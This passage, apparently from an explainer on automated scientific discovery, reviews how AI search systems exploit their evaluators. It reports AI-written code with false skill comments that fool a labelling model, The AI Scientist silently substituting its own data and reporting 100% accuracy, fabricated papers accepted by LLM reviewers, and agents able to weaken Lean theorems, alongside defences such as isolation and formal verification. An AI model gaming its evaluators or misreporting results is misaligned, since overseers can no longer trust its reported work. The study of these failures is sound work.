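The search replaced a correct solution with a useless program because the useless program scored higher. If that program asked one guard plain questions, starting with Door B, and acted on the answers, it would average $70, the same as opening a door at random. Provided the guards kept to their roles, the angel would lead it to the $110, but the devil and the gatekeeper would always lead it to a wrong door, worth $50 on average.

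### Judges that believe the candidate

A false comment in a program's code can change how a language model evaluates the program. Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in ACES, a system that builds a varied collection of programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labeled each one with the skills it required, chosen from a list of ten. The system used these labels to place each puzzle in the collection.

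In a test that started with only three puzzles, the model writing the code began adding comments that claimed skills the puzzle didn't need. The labelling model copied these claims into its labels. Much of the collection was simple code with false descriptions, though it appeared to cover a wide range of skills. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments.

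Dharna and colleagues also describe an evolutionary search that used a reward model, which is a model trained to give scores. The search drifted towards exploiting this model until the researchers replaced it with a judge that compared candidates and was harder to exploit.

A candidate can also raise its score by matching the judge's phrasing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports this in agents that revise themselves to score higher with a language-model judge. One revision raised the score without adding anything of substance. It broke no rules and used no tools, so a check only for forbidden actions would have missed it.

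The same paper shows that people can overfit a judge too. The researchers adjusted the judge's prompt until its labels matched human ones in 80% of 15 cases. With the same prompt, agreement on the full set of 54 was only 51.9%. If the 15 cases were among the 54, the judge agreed with people on only about 41% of the others. Researchers who report a judge's accuracy therefore need to measure it on cases they didn't use to write its prompt.

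### Faults in automated research

The judges in The AI Scientist choose between experiments using measured results as well as text. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether this leads to sound research, using the second version of The AI Scientist and a similar system called Agent Laboratory. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could rely on memorised answers.

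The researchers looked for four faults. The first was choosing easy benchmarks (benchmarks are standard datasets for comparing methods). Each system had to choose four datasets from a randomly ordered list of 20, which ranged from easy to hard and had coded names. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly when it saw only the names. When the researchers added the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, the share of its choices from the easiest fifth rose from 18% to 47%.

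The second fault was data leakage, or using the test data during training. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hadn't trained on the test data would be expected to score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system exceeded these limits by training on the test data. However, in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated, and three of these runs reported 100% accuracy. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change, so a reviewer wouldn't have known that the scores came from different data.

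The third was metric misuse, or reporting only the more flattering of two measures. The researchers defined two equally valid measures and corrupted the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. They found no sign that either system deliberately hid the worse result, but the choice of measure was often arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one measure in all 20 runs when the task description listed that measure first, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the other came first. The AI Scientist used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs.

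The fourth fault, selecting a result after seeing the test scores, matters most for a search. The judge chose among five experiments. In the original set, the same experiment was best on the training data, the validation data and the final test. Luo and colleagues then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else.

| Judge's choice | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
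|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A test set gives a fair estimate only if nobody uses it to choose the winner. Once the judge has seen the test scores, the winner's score is partly a product of the selection, and the paper will overstate how well the method works, even if every experiment was run honestly. The judge's use of the scores could be defended, since good training results followed by a poor test score are a familiar sign of overfitting. The developers caused the problem by showing the judge test scores that they should have withheld.

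Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect these faults. For each fault, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. The table shows how often the model correctly decided whether the fault was present.

| Fault | From the paper alone | With logs and code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
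| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the test | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, Gemini did about as well as guessing. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist also reads only the finished manuscript. With the logs and code, Gemini found 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. These figures may be optimistic, because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work and the researchers had to insert examples by hand.

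The study covers only two systems, and Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that wrote The AI Scientist's code because the original was no longer available. A newer model might handle data more carefully, but the system would still select on test scores if the developers kept showing them to the judge.

### Unsound papers and automated review

A manuscript can also describe research that never took place. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write papers with invented results and gave them to three OpenAI models to review. One of these was o4-mini, the model used in the 2026 version of the Automated Reviewer.

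Jiang and colleagues calibrated the panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, choosing a threshold that would accept about 32% of them, as the conference had. At that threshold, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 presented the invented results, so the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions. The researchers emphasise a higher figure, 82%, which comes from a slightly lower threshold.

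The reviews often contained warnings that had no effect on the decision. The o3 reviewer raised integrity concerns most often, in 26% to 51% of the papers, but gave between a quarter and a half of those papers a score high enough for acceptance. The o4-mini reviewer raised concerns about only a few papers and accepted most of those.

Asking the models to look for fabrication didn't solve the problem. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, it raised the share with at least one warning from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 44%. Although some of the additional acceptances may have been real papers, the models were poor at telling real papers from fabricated ones. o3 did best, flagging 82% of the fabricated papers, but it also flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers.

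No people reviewed the fabricated papers, so the study can't show whether a human panel would have done better. The reviewers were also models from 2025. But GPT-5 wrote the papers without feedback from these reviewers, and a search that repeatedly revised its highest-scoring papers would probably get more unsound work accepted.

### No known exploit of Co-Scientist's tournament

No published account appears to describe a hypothesis that exploited Co-Scientist's tournament. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such an exploit would be hard to recognise. Georgiev and colleagues could spot false scores in one of their mathematical problems because those scores exceeded a proven limit, and outside programmers could run Sakana AI's kernels. An Elo rating has no such limit, and it usually takes an experiment to tell whether a hypothesis won on its merits or through persuasive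 writing.

Google's collaborators ran experiments on only a few of the hypotheses. In Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, calls Google's 2025 study "more of a showcase paper".

A tournament can also go wrong without an exploit if its judge is consistently biased. Of particular concern are biases towards candidates in a certain position in the prompt, of a certain length or with a confident style. Each can be present from the first match, before any candidate has adapted to the judge.

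Agent Laboratory's tendency to take the first four datasets shows how strong the effect of position can be, although choosing from a list of 20 is different from comparing two hypotheses. In an Elo tournament, a smaller bias, such as picking the first of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time, would make being first worth 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 rating points. Shuffling the order for every match turns the bias into noise that averages out, but the advantage persists if, for example, new hypotheses always come first.

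*ReviewerToo* (2025) uses a language-model judge and Elo ratings to rank peer reviews. As precautions, it shuffles the order of the reviews, hides who wrote them and standardises their formatting. Its judge reportedly disagreed with human inspection in less than 3% of cases. That is encouraging for reviews, whose quality people can largely assess by reading them, but reading a biological hypothesis can't establish whether it is true. Co-Scientist relies partly on simulated debates to reduce the effect of order, but it doesn't hold these debates for lower-ranked hypotheses.

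Shuffling doesn't correct a bias toward length, because a long hypothesis is long in every match. Earlier research on chatbots found that language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. If Co-Scientist's judge preferred the longer of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time, the longer one would again gain about 70 points. Co-Scientist's revisions of leading hypotheses probably make many of them longer. Later hypotheses could then earn higher ratings even if the science didn't improve.

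The closest recent evidence on confident style comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that the acceptance rate of papers with invented results doubled depending on their presentation. That difference reflects the size of the claims as well as the style, and the reviewers in the study scored papers individually instead of comparing them. Comparison may be harder to fool, as it was in the search whose reward model failed, but one recollection of one project is weak evidence.

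None of these figures measures Co-Scientist's own judge, so the size of its biases is unknown. Google could measure them fairly easily by repeating matches with the hypotheses in reverse order, or by rewriting a hypothesis to be longer or more confident without changing its content and checking whether its rating rises.

### What experts and laboratories can correct

Google's defence is that the ranking isn't the final check on a hypothesis. The system also checks hypotheses against the literature, a scientist would always be involved, according to Nature Asia, and laboratories test some of the leading hypotheses. Dharna and colleagues argue more broadly that an automated research system can learn to game a laboratory or a peer-review process, but that science can overturn false results through methods such as independent replication and mathematical proof.

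Laboratory tests are the strongest part of this defence. A drug that wins the tournament because its hypothesis is persuasively written has no advantage when it is tested on leukaemia cells. The experiment may have its own faults, but they are unlikely to be the same as the judge's.

Expert review is a weaker check because experts also work from text. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert ratings of research proposals hardly predicted how the finished projects would score. Experts can also miss errors that anyone could find by looking up a paper's sources. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 AI-fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, two-thirds of which were complete inventions. The 100 citations appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. The study doesn't show how many fabricated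 citations reviewers caught in other papers.

Experts and experiments can reject a bad hypothesis that the judge ranked highly. But even perfect ones can't recover a good hypothesis that it ranked too low, because that hypothesis never reaches them. The judge's verdicts also shape later hypotheses, so a bias can steer the search away from a promising idea before the system has written it down.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 hypotheses would work, and the judge places five of them among the 30 shown to experts. The experts might pick all five, and every laboratory test might succeed, while the other 15 remained untested. The laboratory results would look the same even if the judge had left out those 15 only because they were short and cautiously worded.

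## Checks that catch false winners

Repairing an evaluator takes the least time and compute before the search has built on its flaws. A full AlphaEvolve experiment may need thousands of language-model calls over several days, while testing the set-up takes only one candidate.

### Before the run

The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* tested a set-up by running the starting program and the evaluator in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and looking at the scores and a picture of the result. A critique agent then reviewed the set-up for loopholes. This agent is a language model whose prompt lists the patterns that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen lead to exploits.

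Users said the critique helped them find flaws in their evaluators sooner. The researchers call it effective against common exploits, but describe many of their tools as simple first attempts supported by limited evidence. They don't report how many exploits the agent caught or missed. Exploits remained common once the runs began, which isn't surprising, since a list of known exploits offers little protection against new ones.

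The assistant that helped users write their evaluators could also damage the code. One participant complained that asking it to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". Users therefore need to repeat the test stage after every change, which takes little effort.

Some checks have to continue during the run. The evolved programs could exceed 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians rarely read them, looking at pictures of the constructions instead. They also added separate measures of rule-breaking so they could ask for the best score without violations. In the earlier tiling example, such a measure would distinguish the valid layout from the invalid one, since both have a cost of 6.

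### Limiting what a candidate can change

AlphaEvolve's markers keep the language model's edits out of protected code. Cheng and colleagues saw more frequent and subtler exploits when the model had no such restriction and could rewrite whole files. They give no counts, but the deleted memory limit and the incomplete data transfer both came from such rewrites.

Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also recommend removing any code the search doesn't need before allowing rewrites. They compare a limit on the number of changed lines to the penalties in reinforcement learning that keep a model close to its previous version. The drawback of restricting edits is that a new algorithm may require a full rewrite.

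A small edit can still be an exploit. The cache program that kept every token came from an edit that removed one short piece of code. Restrictions on editing don't cover code that nobody thought to protect.

Running the evaluator in a separate process and having it read the candidate's answer as plain data protects the scoring code from interference. This takes some extra programming but very little computation. Isolation doesn't help when the scoring code omits a condition. An evaluator that doesn't check for four-cycles would still give the two-halves graph a score of 625.

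### Vesper's second agent

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search system from the Japanese company NEC. Coding agents write the candidate programs and can test and correct them before submission. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars flagged programs from becoming parents, so later programs can't inherit an exploit that the agent recognises.

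The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, with two runs per condition and a budget of 40 million tokens each. In some conditions, the coding agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. The table gives the average number of candidates and flags per run, and the best valid score from either run.

| Search model | Database | Second agent | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
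|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

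Without the second agent, the highest score from GPT-5.2-Codex was over 10 billion. This is impossible, because the circles can't cover more area than the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from these runs before reporting the best valid one.

The second agent didn't raise the best score with GPT-5.2-Codex, although Ishibashi and colleagues state that it improved the results. The best score was the same in runs without the database and lower in runs with it. The agent also used part of the budget, so the runs that included it produced about a quarter fewer candidates. With the cheaper model, the agent flagged nothing and the scores were lower, although two runs per condition are too few to rule out chance.

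The study gives no false-alarm rate and describes no human check of the flags. If the second agent wrongly flagged 5% of honest programs, about 16 of the 26 flags in the first row would be false alarms. The number of exploits the agent missed is also unknown.

The second agent is itself a language-model judge. It ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so in half of the conditions it inspected the work of a more capable model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The impossible scores appeared only with the stronger model, which supports this conclusion, but the comparison covers just two models on one problem.

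Detecting cheating in circle packing hardly requires a language model, because a short program can check whether a packing is valid. Each Vesper agent worked in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code, so moving that code out of the agents' reach might have prevented some of the exploits. A second agent would be more useful for tasks in which nobody can write down all the conditions in advance.

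Barring a program can also discard a good idea. In one of Cheng and colleagues' projects, a program timed out after 600 seconds. After the language model repaired it, it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. The problem in that case was slowness rather than cheating, but a flagged program may also contain a useful idea, so repairing and rescoring it may be better than discarding it.

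### Testing the winner again

Once a run is over, only a few programs remain, so users can afford checks that would be too slow for thousands of candidates.

A held-out evaluation shows how much of the winner's score came from luck or overfitting, as when Google tested its scheduling function on newer data. The evaluation uses data that could have guided the search, and choosing among finalists by their held-out scores biases the winner's score upward again. If a user tests ten equally good finalists and keeps the best, its score will be too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations of the test's noise.

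An independently written evaluator may reveal an exploit that fresh data scored by the same faulty code won't. A programmer who works only from the problem statement is unlikely to repeat the original evaluator's omission. Outside programmers exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups in much this way. But a language model that writes both evaluators from one description could make the same mistake in each.

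For circle packing, the second evaluator simply reads the position and radius of each circle, 78 numbers in all, and checks that all 26 circles lie inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. For computer systems, Cheng and colleagues suggest testing programs first on a rough cost model, then on increasingly detailed simulators, and finally on the real system. The last test would expose a program that had exploited a simulator.

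Rounding can also create a false winner. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator tolerates overlaps of up to one millionth. Shrinking every radius by a millionth makes such a packing valid but lowers its score by 26 millionths. The best scores from Vesper's two search models differ by only about 10 millionths, so with that tolerance nobody could be sure which was better. If the coordinates are fractions, a computer can check the packing exactly, without rounding.

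Exact arithmetic is not enough to check a shape that moves. The moving-sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. Georgiev and colleagues also gave AlphaEvolve a three-dimensional version, in which a solid object must pass through a corridor with turns. A simple evaluator would check the object at a finite number of positions along its path. It could miss a corner of the object cutting through a wall as the object moves from one position to the next, and so overestimate how large the object can be.

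Georgiev and colleagues needed a rigorous evaluator for the three-dimensional sofa problem, which has to rule out collisions between checked positions. One way is to calculate the farthest any point of the object can move between two checked positions. If every point is at least that far from the walls at both positions, the object can't touch them in between. This method takes more computing and rejects some objects that would barely fit, so it may underestimate the record but can't overestimate it.

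### From a construction to a proof

These checks cover one object at a time, so a claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof. Georgiev and colleagues combined three systems to get such a proof for the finite-field Kakeya problem. In a space with *p* points along each axis, where *p* is prime, a Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. The goal is to build one with as few points as possible.

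AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on reasoning, wrote a proof that the construction's size is

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

For *p* = 5, this gives a set of 53 of the 125 points in the space, and the set must contain a line in each of 31 directions. A program can confirm the set's size by counting its points.

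AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language for writing mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, readers need to trust only Lean, rather than AlphaEvolve's score or Deep Think's reasoning, but they still need to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one.

The same path failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof relied on elliptic curves, whose number of points varies irregularly from one prime to the next. This made the proof too difficult for AlphaProof. It also meant the size of the set had no exact formula, only an approximation with an error term, so the researchers couldn't test the claim against computed sizes as they could in three dimensions. They had to check the proof by hand.

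Using another language model to check a proof written in ordinary language is faster but much less reliable. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which is built on Deep Think, revises a solution until a checking component accepts it or the system runs out of attempts. In December 2025 it tried 700 open problems collected from the work of Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, 137 of the 200 answers that people could clearly assess were wrong, and only 6.5% were useful.

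### Quantum programs that nobody can run

Formal verification is especially valuable for large quantum programs, because today's quantum computers are too small to run them and ordinary computers can't simulate them. Researchers can, however, test small or restricted designs. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes work from October 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed circuits and an evaluator tested each one on only a sample of inputs. These tests provide evidence that the circuits are correct but don't prove it.

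A month later, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) reported a search that accepts only proven results. For each problem, researchers at Google write a specification in Lean that states what the program must do and how to count its cost. They leave gaps for the program, its cost and the proofs, which teams of Gemini 4 agents fill in.

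The agents can edit the files in their workspace, so they could cheat by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A separate verifier therefore compares every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. Agents from different teams discuss unproven ideas at scheduled conferences, but an idea counts as a result only after it passes the verifier.

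Shirobokov and colleagues measure the resources a program needs by multiplying its number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by its number of T gates, an operation that is resource-intensive on machines with error correction. The largest reduction for a scientific simulation was 11.8-fold, in a model of how hydrogen fuel absorbs energy during nuclear fusion. The new program for that model needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. The reductions were 8.2-fold for a simulation of a light-sensitive molecule and 2.5-fold for one of an enzyme that breaks down drugs.

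The arcsine result shows how much formal verification added to ordinary testing. The agents first used a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, and reduced the cost from more than 108 million to 415,000. They then used Lean to search among programs that are hard to test any other way, and reached 370,000. Ordinary testing was therefore enough for most of the 290-fold reduction, and formal verification made a further 11% cut possible. The fusion and chemistry programs are too large for ordinary testing, so their results depend entirely on the proofs.

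Shirobokov and colleagues first had to build a Lean library for describing quantum programs and reasoning about them, and the agents have to prove each program correct as well as write it.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may state the wrong goal. In the fusion problem, the program has to be accurate only for states that real electrons can occupy. Its main saving comes from the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents more than two electrons from being at the same grid point. This restriction is physically valid, but if the researchers had mistakenly excluded states that do occur, Lean would have accepted a program that gave wrong answers for them. A search can exploit a gap in a specification just as it can exploit one in an evaluator, and the result would still have a valid proof.

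The proof also doesn't establish the full claim of an 11.8-fold improvement, because it bounds only the resources the new program uses. The figure for the older program comes from a published formula and its parameters. The resource measure is also a simplification, since running a quantum program depends on how the hardware connects its qubits and corrects errors as well.

Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) points out that the figures come from Google, whose announcement mentions no independent evaluation. However, Google DeepMind has published the library, the specifications and the verified solutions, so outsiders can repeat the Lean check and read the specifications for mistakes that Lean wouldn't catch.

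*QEDIA* (2026) describes another system for verifying quantum programs, in which Lean confirms that the theorem matches a target fixed in advance and reports which axioms the proof uses. When the system adds new definitions to its library, its lead agent compares them with their mathematical sources. Lean's kernel can't make this comparison because it requires a judgment about meaning.

Even so, a specification is much easier to review than the output of a search, because it is shorter than the programs and proofs it governs and people can examine it once, before the run, instead of inspecting every winner. This makes formal verification the strongest of these checks when researchers can state the goal precisely. It can't replace measurement when the goal depends on how the world behaves. No theorem could have established that the Borg scheduling function would recover 0.7% of Google's computing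 resources, because the saving depended on which jobs people submitted.

### Hypotheses that can't be executed

A hypothesis about a drug or a disease can't be checked by running a program, and there is usually no theorem to prove. A literature search can catch a claim that earlier work contradicts, and experts can reject one that is implausible. Both checks rely on what people already know, so they are weakest when the idea is new. A test on unpublished findings, like the one on antimicrobial resistance, gives some idea of how far to trust a system's ranking, but it doesn't show whether any other hypothesis is true.

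The remaining check is to run experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Generating more hypotheses takes only more computing, but to test them a laboratory has to obtain materials, grow cells and repeat its measurements. A negative result may mean that the experiment failed rather than that the hypothesis is false, so interpreting it can take another round of work.

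Research done entirely on computers can be slow too. In Si and colleagues' study, testing an idea took an average of 103 hours. At that rate, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to test 1,000 ideas. In practice, people test a few ideas, and the automated judge strongly influences which ones.

Laboratories could check for good hypotheses that the judge missed by testing some of its rejects at random, but this takes many tests when good ones are rare. In the earlier example, 15 of the 970 hypotheses that the judge left off its list for the experts would have worked. A laboratory would have to test about 175 of the 970 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.
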